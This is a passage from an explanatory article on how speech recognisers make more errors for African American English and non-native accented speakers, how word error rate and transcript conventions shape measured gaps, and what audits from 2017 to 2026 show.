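# What a decade of accent gaps in speech recognition suggests about dialect gaps in language models

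## How speech recognition is scored and what counts as a gap

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. It captions videos, takes dictation, runs voice assistants and drafts notes from doctors' visits. Since 2017, researchers have compared its errors across groups of English speakers. In nearly every public test, it has made more errors on African American English and non-native accents than on mainstream US English, the variety that American schools and broadcasters treat as standard. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have dialect gaps, but researchers have studied those for less time.

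Speech recognition has about ten years of measured accent gaps. What they suggest about fixing dialect gaps in language models depends partly on how people measured them. A gap is a difference between two scores, and each score depends on who spoke, who wrote the reference transcript and how the text was cleaned up before errors were counted. Changing any one of these can make a gap appear or vanish, even when the software stays the same.

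### The speakers

Many, but not all, African Americans speak African American English (AAE), as do some other people. Papers also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dynamic, rule-governed variety. Its differences from mainstream US English therefore follow regular patterns, the kind software can learn from data.

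The sentence "She be telling people she eight" shows two features of AAE grammar. *Uses of the habitual marker*, an entry in APiCS, an online atlas of language structures, takes it from the linguist Lisa Green. The "be" is habitual, meaning that she tells people this regularly, and it would be wrong for a single occasion. The end of the sentence has no "be", where mainstream US English needs "she is eight". ORAAL's online guide *AAL Linguistic Patterns* gives "He nice" as an example of the same absence. The guide's examples come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), the recorded interviews used in most tests of speech recognition on AAE. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) lists further features, including the missing "-s" in "when he come down here" and the multiple negation in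 "can't nobody tell you it wasn't meant for you".

Other features concern pronunciation. Speakers of AAE often drop the last consonant of a cluster at the end of a word, as in "col" for "cold" and "tes" for "test". The shorter form sounds more like other words. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) count 21 words that differ from "tes" by one sound, including "guess" and "ten". They also study "-in" for "-ing", which is common in most kinds of casual English.

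People use these features to different degrees, and some speak AAE only within close networks, as APiCS's *Survey chapter* points out. Yet most audits sort speakers by race. One way to capture this variation is to measure dialect density, the number of AAE features in a stretch of speech divided by the number of words. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the audit of five companies' recognisers that most later work cites, finds five features in the 13 words of "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name", a density of 0.38.

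A non-native accent is the way someone pronounces English when it is not their first language. The label covers speakers who bring different sound systems to English, such as those whose first language is Mandarin or Spanish. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) lists grouping such speakers together as "non-native" among the harms that speech technology can do.

### Inside a recogniser

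A modern recogniser has an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and usually a decoder, which turns those numbers into words. Papers from around 2020 instead describe an acoustic model, which did roughly the encoder's job. Many systems also draw on a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. In an example from Koenecke and colleagues, the model might give "fence" a 5% chance after "the dog jumped over the".

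That probability helps when the sound is ambiguous. If a speaker says "she failed the tes", the audio alone could be "test" or "guess", and the language model makes "test" the more likely output. It can also cause errors. A language model trained on little AAE will give "she eight" a low probability, and the output may become "she ate" or "she's eight".

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, distinguish three designs now in use:

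- **No language model.** The system maps audio straight to letters. Their example is Wav2Vec2.
- **A language model learned from transcripts.** OpenAI's Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, and its decoder picked up which words tend to follow which.
- **A pretrained language model attached.** The encoder feeds its numbers into a model that had already trained on a mass of written text, which raised an obvious worry about speakers whose grammar is rare in writing.

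### Counting errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript, the reference, and counts the changes that separate them:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the speaker says "She be telling people she eight" and the recogniser returns "she telling people that she ate". It has dropped "be", added "that" and replaced "eight" with "ate". Three errors in six words give a WER of 50%. The number of insertions has no limit, so a recogniser that adds enough words can score above 100%.

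Now vary the reference. The outputs below are invented, but the tidied-up transcript is the sort of thing a well-meaning typist produces.

| Reference transcript | Recogniser's output | S | D | I | N | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she be telling people she eight | she telling people that she ate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| she be telling people she eight | she's telling people she's eight | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
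| she's telling people she's eight | she's telling people she's eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| she's telling people she's eight | she be telling people she eight | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 60% |

In the last row, the recogniser reproduced exactly what the woman said but got the worst score in the table, because the typist had standardised her wording in the reference. The output in the row above scores perfectly but has the wrong meaning, because "she's telling people" loses the sense that she does it all the time. A standardised reference can therefore hide a gap if the recogniser standardises speech in the same way, or create one if the recogniser transcribes the speaker's exact words.

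In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) collected four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL and scored them against one another, treating one as the reference and another as machine output. The "error rates" between humans ranged from about 10% to 20%. Two recognisers' scores changed by around 5 points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. The largest share of the differences they could classify came from verbatim style, meaning whether the transcriber keeps "um", false starts and repetitions. AAE grammar came second. One transcription company told its typists to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", but those two aims conflict when a speaker uses habitual "be". That company's recogniser, trained on such typists' work,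 produced transcripts similar to theirs.

Several recent gaps between groups are about five points. Those gaps are not necessarily artefacts, because a sloppy reference transcript raises measured errors for everyone and distorts the gap only if it is sloppier for one group. Heuser and colleagues had no matching set of mainstream speech, so they could not measure how much the effect differs between groups. There is some reason to expect a larger effect for AAE, because it has fewer settled spellings.

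Researchers try to remove such noise by cleaning both texts before they count errors. In their 2020 audit, Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask", "gonna" to "going to" and "tryna" to "trying to", and deleted fillers and swear words, which different recognisers handle differently. Without the rule for "tryna", a recogniser that wrote "trying to" would be marked as making two errors, even though it had recognised the words correctly. OpenAI built on the audit's steps in the cleaning package it released with Whisper, and many later papers simply use that package.

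Numbers cause the same trouble in every variety of English. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) compares several ways of normalising them, across languages and recognisers, to show how far number format alone can shift WER on a common benchmark. *ETC-Bench* (2026) argues more generally that WER conflates a model's performance with the conventions of the transcript. In *mu-bench* (2026), a language model rewrites each output towards the reference before scoring, because "52" may stand for "fifty-two" or "five two" and only the reference shows which. Its makers acknowledge that this rewriting can also erase real mistakes.

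### Where audits go wrong

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual audit for cleaning the text in only one way, comparing only broad groups, and reporting only WER. They tested six commercial services on 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 people without it. The machine transcripts date from October 2023, so the services' rankings are out of date, but the criticisms of the method still apply.

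They scored the same output at five levels of cleaning, from leaving the text alone to deleting fillers, word fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases. On the speech of people with aphasia, Whisper beat Amazon's service with minimal cleaning but lost to it with the heaviest cleaning, and both differences were statistically significant. Six people with aphasia said which transcript they would want, and all six chose the most heavily cleaned one. That preference probably does not carry over directly to AAE, because rewriting "she be" as "she is" changes the speaker's meaning, while deleting a stutter does not.

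Broad groups also hid differences between speakers. The standard comparison put WER for people with aphasia 6 to 10 points above that of the control group. When Mei and colleagues split the people with aphasia by type, average WER was 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words, and 13% for those with fluent aphasia, compared with 7% for controls.

Comparing speakers only by accent can also hide a racial gap. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, reanalysed Fair-Speech, which contains recordings of 593 people speaking commands to a smart device. Several non-native groups appeared to be recognised better than native English speakers, the reverse of what most studies find. When Herron and colleagues divided the native speakers by ethnicity, they found that high error rates for Black native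 speakers had raised the average error rate for native speakers as a whole. Anyone who read only the first result would have concluded that accents no longer matter and missed the racial gap.

WER gives every wrong word the same weight. If the speaker says "the metrics", the outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both score 50%. More seriously, WER does not single out hallucinations, where the transcript contains words that nobody said. Mei and colleagues repeat a case from earlier research in which a speaker mentioned falling ill with something viral and Whisper added that the speaker "took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". They confirmed 56 hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them in the speech of people with aphasia, and none from the other five services. That is a rate of at least 0.9%, which would be hard to notice in an average WER but is high enough to concern a hospital.

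An audit's results also depend on how it averages errors. Mei and colleagues pooled each group's words as if they were one long recording. When they averaged file by file instead, the error rates were 4 to 9 points higher, though the gap between the groups hardly changed. Herron and colleagues want each speaker's errors averaged first, so that one talkative person does not dominate a group's score. These differences alone often make error rates from two papers not comparable.

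The other is the number of speakers. Herron and colleagues give the minimum for each group as

n > 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

where δ is the gap in WER, σ the spread between speakers, and the two z terms fix how much risk of a false alarm or a missed gap the auditor accepts. For a gap of 10 points and a spread of 15, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group. More recordings of the same people barely help. And because δ enters as a square, a gap of 5 points needs four times as many, some 140 per group, if speakers still vary as much. Small gaps are expensive to prove, so a finding of "no significant difference" from a small study says little.

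### Absolute and ratio gaps

Suppose a recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for one group and 15% for another, and years later its successor gets 8% and 3% wrong. The difference between the groups has fallen from 15 percentage points to 5, but the ratio of their error rates has risen from 2 to about 2.7, so whether the gap has narrowed depends on which measure is used.

Suppose the error rate falls from 30% to 8% for one group of speakers, a 73% reduction, and from 15% to 3% for another, an 80% reduction. The absolute gap, one error rate minus the other, shrinks from 15 points to 5, while the ratio gap, one rate divided by the other, grows from 2.0 to 2.7. These numbers are invented but plausible. The two measures move in opposite directions like this when errors fall quickly for everyone but by a slightly larger percentage for the group that was already ahead.

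The absolute gap is the better guide to how much trouble errors cause a person. In a transcript of 1,000 words, the worse-served speaker used to have 150 more mistakes to correct than the other speaker and now has 50 more. The ratio gap is better for asking whether progress reached both groups equally, and for comparing systems or recordings of different difficulty, since it does not depend on the overall level of error. But it becomes unstable when error rates are near zero. A drop from 3% to 2% in the lower error rate would by itself raise the ratio from 2.7 to 4.0.

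Ginjala and colleagues' comparison of nine recognisers shows how the ratio between groups' error rates can mislead on its own. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, 8.45%, but this was still 3.0 times its 2.79% rate for white speakers. Wav2Vec2 had the smallest ratio between its worst-served and best-served ethnic groups, 1.6, so someone choosing by ratio alone would pick it despite its 41.6% error rate for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues advise publishing each group's error rate alongside the relative measure, which seems plainly right, since readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio from the two rates.

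Some papers use a third figure, the difference between a group's error rate and the average for the whole dataset, expressed as a percentage of that average. If two groups of equal size have error rates of 30% and 15%, the average is 22.5%, and the worse-served group is "33% worse". The ratio gap for the same data is 2.0. The ratio also depends on whether it compares errors or successes. Tests of language models usually report accuracy, and in the invented example the ratio of accuracies shrinks from 1.21 (85% against 70%) to 1.05 (97% against 92%), while the ratio of errors grows. Readers comparing speech results with language-model results first need to convert them to the same measure.

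### Language models and two kinds of gap

Developers first pre-train a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusting it whenever it predicts badly. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a given text. Koenecke and colleagues describe it as roughly the number of reasonable continuations the model has at each step, so lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then post-train it using example answers and ratings. People cannot rate every answer, so developers often train a reward model on a sample of human preferences, use it to score the other answers, and train the assistant to give answers that score well. Dialect can enter through the pre-training text, the example answers, or the tastes of the people who gave the ratings. De Timmerman and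 colleagues see the remedy in the data for both pre-training and post-training.

These gaps come in two kinds. In a quality gap, the system works less well for speakers of one dialect, for instance by solving fewer problems when they are phrased in AAE. In a judgement gap, it rates or describes a speaker less favourably because of dialect or accent, for instance by marking down a job applicant for writing "he nice". This distinction follows one that Lin and colleagues draw for speech technology between unequal service and harm to a group's standing. The two kinds can overlap. Lin and colleagues count the misrecognition of habitual "be" as demeaning as well as inaccurate, because people who read the transcript tend to blame the speaker. But WER measures only quality gaps, because a plain recogniser transcribes speech without evaluating the speaker. A language model could have no quality gap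 and still have a judgement gap.

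## Error rates for African American English speakers, 2017 to 2026

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), one of the earliest academic audits of a commercial speech recogniser, checked the captions on 80 videos from an online trend called the "accent tag". In these videos, people say where they come from and then read out words that are pronounced differently across dialects, such as "caramel", "pecan" and "lawyer". Eight men and eight women came from each of five places: California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The captions were least accurate for the Scottish speakers, and less accurate for women than for men.

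The word list was a hard test because isolated words give a language model no context. Even so, when Tatman recorded one American woman reading it slowly and clearly, then shifted the pitch of her voice to make seven versions, YouTube got only nine of 434 words wrong. The videos provided no evidence about AAE because the speakers had not stated their race and Tatman chose not to guess.

A follow-up in the same year did compare speakers by race. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on four dialects of American English. YouTube's error rates differed reliably by race and dialect, and were lowest for white speakers and speakers of General American. Bing's rates differed too, but not by enough to rule out chance. Neither system showed a reliable gap between men and women, although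 the first study had found a clear one.

Inconsistent results like these are what one would expect from small samples. Tatman had 16 speakers per region, and the formula that Herron and colleagues use requires about 35 per group to establish even a 10-point gap. Bing may have been equally accurate for Black and white speakers, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Word lists also did not show how well recognisers transcribed everyday speech.

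### Five companies' recognisers in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues used real conversation and a much larger sample. They ran recorded interviews through the speech-to-text services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and submitted their results in October 2019, so the transcripts are at least that old. The interviews with Black speakers came from three CORAAL sites: Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina. The interviews with white speakers came from the Sacramento and rural Humboldt County sites of a similar collection, Voices of California.

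They cut snippets of 5 to 50 seconds from these interviews, using only parts where the interviewee alone spoke. They then matched the snippets from Black and white speakers so that both sets had similar distributions of age, gender and snippet length. That left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, a total of 19.8 hours.

Averaged over the five services, WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 points and a ratio of 1.8. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates, 27% and 15%. Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%, possibly because it transcribed in real time while the others seem to have processed each whole snippet first. Even Microsoft's service had a higher error rate for Black speakers than Apple's had for white speakers. The ratio varied between services. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With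 Audio Classification* (2023) puts Google's at around 1.6.

Average error rates understate how often a transcript was useless. Koenecke and colleagues treated a snippet as unusable if the five services got more than half its words wrong on average. By that standard, 23% of Black speakers' snippets were unusable, against 1.6% of white speakers'. The ratio, about 14, depends heavily on the cut-off, since one far out in the tail magnifies any difference in averages. But people who rely on captions or dictation notice failures more than the average, so these percentages are probably more informative for them than average error rates.

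Black men had the highest word error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. White men and women had closer rates, at 21% and 17%.

The differences between places were just as large. A linguist measured the dialect density of 50 snippets from each CORAAL site.

| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Mean dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
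| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | not coded |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | not coded |

In Rochester, where speakers used few AAE features, the services did almost as well as in Sacramento. Errors also rose with the density of AAE features across individual snippets, and the men's snippets had a higher density than the women's (0.13 against 0.096), which fits the men's higher error rates. This is evidence that the recognisers had trouble with the dialect rather than with some general property of Black speakers' voices, but it is weaker than it looks because the sites also differed in other ways.

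All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so some of the gap could be regional. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that error rates were linked to dialect density and were similar in Sacramento and Humboldt, two quite different parts of California.

### Vocabulary, grammar and sound

Koenecke and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the recognisers was at fault. They had to test this indirectly because the companies do not publish how their systems work.

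Words missing from the recognisers' vocabularies could not explain the 16-point gap between Black and white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues approximated each service's vocabulary by collecting every word that appeared in its transcripts. Google's came to 8,852 words and covered 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers said and 98.6% of those that the white speakers said. The figures for the other services were also 98% to 99%.

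Grammar was the next suspect. If the language model inside a recogniser expects mainstream US English, AAE sentences should have a higher perplexity, which Koenecke and colleagues calculated as follows:

perplexity = exp( −(1/(N−1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here x₁ to x_N are the words of the snippet, P is the probability the model assigned to each word given the words before it, and the sum runs from the second word to the last. A model that assigned every word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50.

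Koenecke and colleagues could not access the companies' own language models, so they used three public ones as stand-ins. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. Perplexity was 115 for Black speakers and 153 for white speakers with Transformer-XL, 52 and 68 with GPT, and 45 and 55 with GPT-2.

Yet the same models did badly on sentences that omit a form of "be", a typical feature of AAE grammar. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". It was 570 for "where they from" and 20 with "are" restored. The gap was much smaller for "we able to fight for the cause", which had a perplexity of 54, compared with 51 for the version with "we're".

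The two results are compatible. The Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280) in about the same amount of speech, which makes text easier to predict. Grammatical features of AAE were also rare in these interviews. An average 47-word snippet had 3.5 pronunciation features and only 0.5 grammatical ones, so even a heavy penalty on each grammatical feature would barely change the average. The test is good evidence that grammar did not cause most of the gap in 2020. It does not show how much the language model hurt accuracy in sentences where someone dropped a "be", which matters more for a speaker whose grammar is further from the mainstream than for the average speaker.

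For the last test, Koenecke and colleagues searched the interviews for phrases of five to eight words that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". They found 206. With the words held constant, the gap remained:

| Service | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 points | 1.9 |
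| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 points | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 points | 2.1 |
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 points | 2.3 |

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was in the acoustic models, probably because they had been trained on too little audio from Black speakers. The training-data explanation is an inference, though a natural one, because none of the companies had said what its training data contained.

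Because the gap persists on identical phrases, differences in vocabulary and grammar cannot fully explain it. But phrases used by both groups rarely contain AAE grammar, so the comparison could not have shown whether that grammar also causes errors. The comparison also controls only for wording. If the Black speakers' recordings were of lower quality, their error rates would be higher even on identical phrases.

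### The Princeville tapes

Some of the recordings were worse. ORAAL dates the Princeville interviews to between August 2003 and June 2004, and the interviewers used cassette tapes that were later digitised. Interviewers at the other four sites used digital recorders, between 2014 and 2017. Human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets, compared with 11% of the Californian ones. Koenecke and colleagues mention all this but thought it unlikely to affect their main results, which barely changed when they left out the snippets with questionable content.

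Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, examined the role of the recordings themselves. They ran a large version of OpenAI's Whisper on the 2021 release of CORAAL, which had seven sets of interviews. The Princeville set and an older set from Washington were recorded on tape. A set from Manhattan's Lower East Side was recorded digitally, but the interviewees did not have their own microphones.

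Those three had the highest error rates when Whisper transcribed whole interviews: 33.16% for Princeville, 26.55% for the Lower East Side and 22.12% for the older Washington set. The other four ranged from 13.67% to 21.05%. (One sentence in the paper lists the sites in an order that would give Princeville the 26.55%, but the discussion that follows and the alphabetical order in the paper's tables support the figures given here.) The pattern suggests that recording method may affect error rates, though the older Washington set was only about one percentage point worse than Atlanta, which was recorded digitally.

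Next, Li and colleagues cut the interviews into single utterances. Whisper's WER in Princeville was now 56%, about double its 25% to 27% at two sites in Georgia. They then tested it on *This Side of the River*, a documentary about the town whose makers had interviewed residents on everyday topics with professional equipment. On 316 utterances by Black residents in the film, Whisper's WER was 29.31%, roughly half its rate on the Princeville interviews, which were recorded with worse microphones.

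Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance". They define a confounder as something that affects the outcome, varies along with the supposed cause and is not itself of interest. Recording quality fits this definition because it affects errors and because Princeville, the site with the densest dialect, was also recorded on cassette. They confirmed that Princeville's language is unusual by training a small language model on each site's transcripts and testing it on those from the other sites. All six models trained on other sites had their highest perplexity on Princeville. Cassette recording and dialect therefore both raise errors at Princeville, and the site figures alone cannot separate the two effects.

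However, the film differs from the cassette recordings in more than the recording medium. The speakers are different, and people being filmed may talk more carefully than they would to a fieldworker with a cassette recorder. Film editors also keep the clips that audiences can follow. Li and colleagues say further work should look at speaking style. The 27-point difference is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the tape's effect on the error rate. The 29% error rate is still no better than Whisper's result on the Georgia sites.

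Their study also has no white speakers, so it can't measure a racial gap. It casts doubt on one of the three sites behind the 2020 figure, but most of the case holds without that site. Washington supplied 39 of the 73 Black speakers, and Koenecke and colleagues used its digital interviews from 2016, not the older tapes. Its median WER was 31%, against 18% and 15% in California. Rochester, also recorded digitally in 2016, had a median of 20%. If tape explained the errors, Washington and Rochester should have similar error rates. Their dialect density differs in the direction that the 2020 explanation predicts, although 13 speakers in Rochester are too few to rely on heavily.

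The tapes probably inflated the 35% average and made the link between dialect density and errors look steeper than it is. They also weaken the identical-phrase test, because an unknown share of the Black speakers' phrases came from Princeville. The test shows that something in the sound caused the gap, but it can't separate pronunciation from tape hiss. The Washington figures are better evidence that pronunciation accounts for much of the gap.

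Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper, training it further on half of the CORAAL utterances and adjusting only its decoder. On held-out utterances, average WER fell by about a fifth, from 34.35% to 27.15%. On the Princeville film, the fine-tuned model's WER was 82.07%, nearly three times the original model's.

They had expected an improvement and offer no diagnosis, but the way they divided the data suggests a partial one. They split it by utterance, so the held-out part probably contained the same speakers in the same rooms, transcribed by the same people. Some of the seven points may therefore reflect the model getting used to CORAAL's conventions. Heuser and colleagues found that swapping one human transcript for another could move a recogniser's score by around five points, so this is a substantial concern. It would not explain a WER above 80% on new recordings from a town in the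 model's own training data. Still, a gain on held-out CORAAL cannot be taken as a gain on AAE in general.

### Speakers from one region

The 2020 audit's other weakness was that its Black and white speakers lived on opposite sides of the country, which calls for a comparison of speakers from the same place. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the five services from 2020 on recordings of long-term residents of Washington State, made under consistent conditions. The study compared African American, white and Mexican American speakers, and members of the Yakama Nation, a Native American people of the region.

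| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

Scott and colleagues presented these error rates at a conference in May 2026, but the table shows how commercial recognisers performed in 2022, the year the paper gives for the evaluation. The same error rates appear in the lead author's master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors from Major Commercial Automatic Speech Recognition* (Scott, 2023), which dates the transcripts to July and August 2022, just before OpenAI released Whisper.

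The paper describes four speakers in each group, but the thesis lists three African American, four white, four Mexican American and five Yakama speakers, as does one of the paper's tables. The speakers read aloud a fable about a cat and some mice, and word lists in the frame "write ___ today". The African American and white speakers read the same word list, but the Mexican American and Yakama speakers read a different one, so the fairest comparison in the table is between the first two groups.

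In those rows, the mean gap is 5 points and the ratio is 1.3. The paper reports highly significant differences between groups, but three people are weak evidence for a claim about Black speakers in the Pacific Northwest. It also describes the gaps as consistent across systems, but the table only partly supports this. Apple and Google each had a gap of 10 points, Amazon had a gap of 2, and IBM had none.

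The study adds controls that make the 10-point gap hard to attribute to recording quality or geography: everyone came from one region, the recordings were of even quality, and both groups read the same words, which also ruled out AAE grammar as a cause. The gap could still come from three individual voices. Reading aloud also makes people speak carefully, so the gap in conversation may well be larger. Scott summarises an earlier audit by Wassink and colleagues (2022), which ran Microsoft's service on roughly the same speakers and included their conversation. Error rates there were also higher for African American speakers than for white speakers.

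Scott's thesis includes one comparison over time, between IBM's old and new models on the same recordings. IBM was about to retire the old model, the kind that Koenecke and colleagues would have tested. The old model's WER was 26% for African American speakers and 22% for white speakers, while the new model's was 21% for both. However, the number of errors for Mexican American speakers rose from 3,165 to 3,889. Amazon's service had the lowest error rates in the study. Scott worked for Amazon at the time, though not on its recogniser, and disclosed this.

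### What can be compared across years

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the 2020 audit, with both groups of speakers and the same snippets. The closest result comes from Speechmatics, a British speech recognition company, which announced in autumn 2021 that its new software was 82.8% accurate for African American voices on data from the 2020 study. That implies a WER of about 17%. The company credited training on 1.1 million hours of audio, up from 30,000, most of it unlabelled and from the internet. The Next Web's *Startup harnesses self-supervised learning to tackle speech recognition biases* (2021) presented this as a way to overcome the shortage of audio from Black speakers.

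Speechmatics compared its result with 68.6% accuracy for both Google and Amazon, and advertised 45% fewer errors. According to NBC DFW's *A Start-Up Says Its Voice Recognition Tech Beats Google and Amazon*, the rivals' figures came from the 2020 Stanford study. Speechmatics was therefore comparing its 2021 software with Google and Amazon software from 2019 or earlier, which both companies had presumably updated by then.

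Even if the number is accurate, it does not show that the gap shrank or establish Speechmatics' claim to have dramatically reduced bias, because the company gave no figure for white speakers. White speakers' errors may have fallen by a larger percentage, in which case the ratio between the two groups' error rates grew.

OpenAI's own test of Whisper has the same shortcoming. Li and colleagues cite its average WER of 19.6% on CORAAL, near the 22.2% they measured, and note that OpenAI did not break the result down by site. CORAAL also has no white comparison group. The corpus has grown since the 2020 audit, which used three of its sites, and the 2021 release had seven sets of interviews, so "WER on CORAAL" refers to different people in different papers.

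How the audio is divided can affect error rates more than the choice of software. Whisper had a WER of 33% on the Princeville interviews when given whole recordings, including the interviewer's speech, and 56% when Li and colleagues gave it single utterances. That 23-point difference is larger than the racial gap of 2020. Rules for cleaning transcripts also affect error rates. Scott counted "write" for "right" as correct, which was sensible for word lists but gives a lower error rate than a stricter count.

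| Recogniser | Transcripts made | Kind of speech | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, mean | by October 2019 | Interview snippets | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Speechmatics (its own figure) | 2021 | Data from the 2020 audit | 17% | not given | unknown | unknown |
| Four companies, mean | July–August 2022 | Reading aloud | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.3 |
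| Whisper | by 2024 | Whole CORAAL interviews | 22% | none tested | unknown | unknown |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | by 2026 | Commands to a device | 8% | 3% | 6 points | 3.0 |

The last row is the recogniser with the lowest error rate for Black speakers among the nine that Ginjala and colleagues compared in 2026.

Black speakers had the higher error rate in all three rows that include both groups, and these comparisons are sound within the limits of each sample. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the speakers are different every time and the speech changed from conversation to reading and then to short commands. The absolute gap seems to fall from 16 points to around 5 or 6, but easier material shrinks absolute gaps by itself. The ratio of the two error rates falls and then rises. Recognisers very likely make fewer errors on AAE now than they did in 2019, given how far error rates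 have come down everywhere. However, these results don't show whether the gap between Black and white speakers has narrowed at all, in points or in proportion.

Measuring how error rates for African American English speakers have changed would require testing recognisers from across the period on one fixed set of recordings. The old commercial services are gone, but Koenecke and colleagues put the data and code behind their results online, so a new test could start from their baseline. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test for other accents, which ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on the same collections of speech. Those collections cover second-language speakers and accents of the British Isles, and none was built to test African American English.

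## Error rates for non-native accents, 2018 to 2026

The 16-recogniser test by Metzger and colleagues is the main evidence on whether the gap for non-native accents has changed. Earlier tests are good evidence that the gap exists, but they used different speakers, tasks and ways of counting errors, so it is hard to identify a trend by comparing their results.

### Early tests, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 the Washington Post worked with two companies to test smart speakers running Amazon's Alexa and Google's Assistant with more than 100 people in nearly 20 cities, according to the Post's article, which NDTV republished. One of the companies, Globalme, asked people to say 70 set commands, such as "Start playing Queen", and checked whether the device responded correctly. The devices did so about 80% of the time for people with Chinese, Indian and Spanish accents. The success rate for native Spanish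 speakers was 6% lower than for people who grew up around California or Washington. Engadget's *Voice assistants still have problems understanding strong accents* (2018) reports a wider gap for requests to play media, with 79.9% accuracy for Spanish accents and 91.8% for the comparison group. The failure rates were therefore 20.1% and 8.2%, a gap of about 12 points and a ratio of about 2.5.

The other company, Pulse Labs, had people read three newspaper headlines to Alexa and compared the headlines with Alexa's transcripts. The Post reported about 30% more inaccuracies for non-native speakers, but the evidence for that figure is weak. Silge (2018) published the analysis behind it in *Amazon Alexa and Accented English*, which covered 20 recordings of non-native speakers and 46 of people with a broadcast-style American accent. Turning Alexa's transcript back into the headline took an average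 of 12.0 single-character changes for the non-native speakers and 8.7 for the other group. A gap that large would turn up by chance nearly one time in five if there were no real difference. Silge estimated that a firm result would need about 90 recordings per group.

Later researchers used larger collections of read speech. DiChristofano and colleagues (2022) tested commercial recognisers on the Speech Accent Archive, in which people from around the world read the same paragraph. Accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, according to Roll and Graham's summary in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). In 2024, Roll and Graham had tested Whisper-large-v3 on English read aloud by people with 14 different first languages.

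*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that the 2024 test scored Whisper against the text speakers were reading, not a transcript of what they said. If a reader says "a" where the page has "the" and Whisper correctly writes "a", that counts as Whisper's error. Learners probably misread more often than native speakers, so this method likely exaggerates the gap. The 2025 paper covers five systems that were new early that year. Their average error rate was 0.7% for US speakers and higher for every non-native group. Among those groups, Hindi speakers had lower error rates and Chinese and Vietnamese speakers had higher ones, in both read and spontaneous speech.

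### Larger models

Roll and Graham tested ten models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft on seven collections of speech to see whether the gap between native and non-native speakers closes as models get bigger and better. They concluded that the relative gap widens. They reported that the error rate for non-native speakers was 244% higher than for native speakers with Whisper's smallest model and 504% higher with its medium-sized model.

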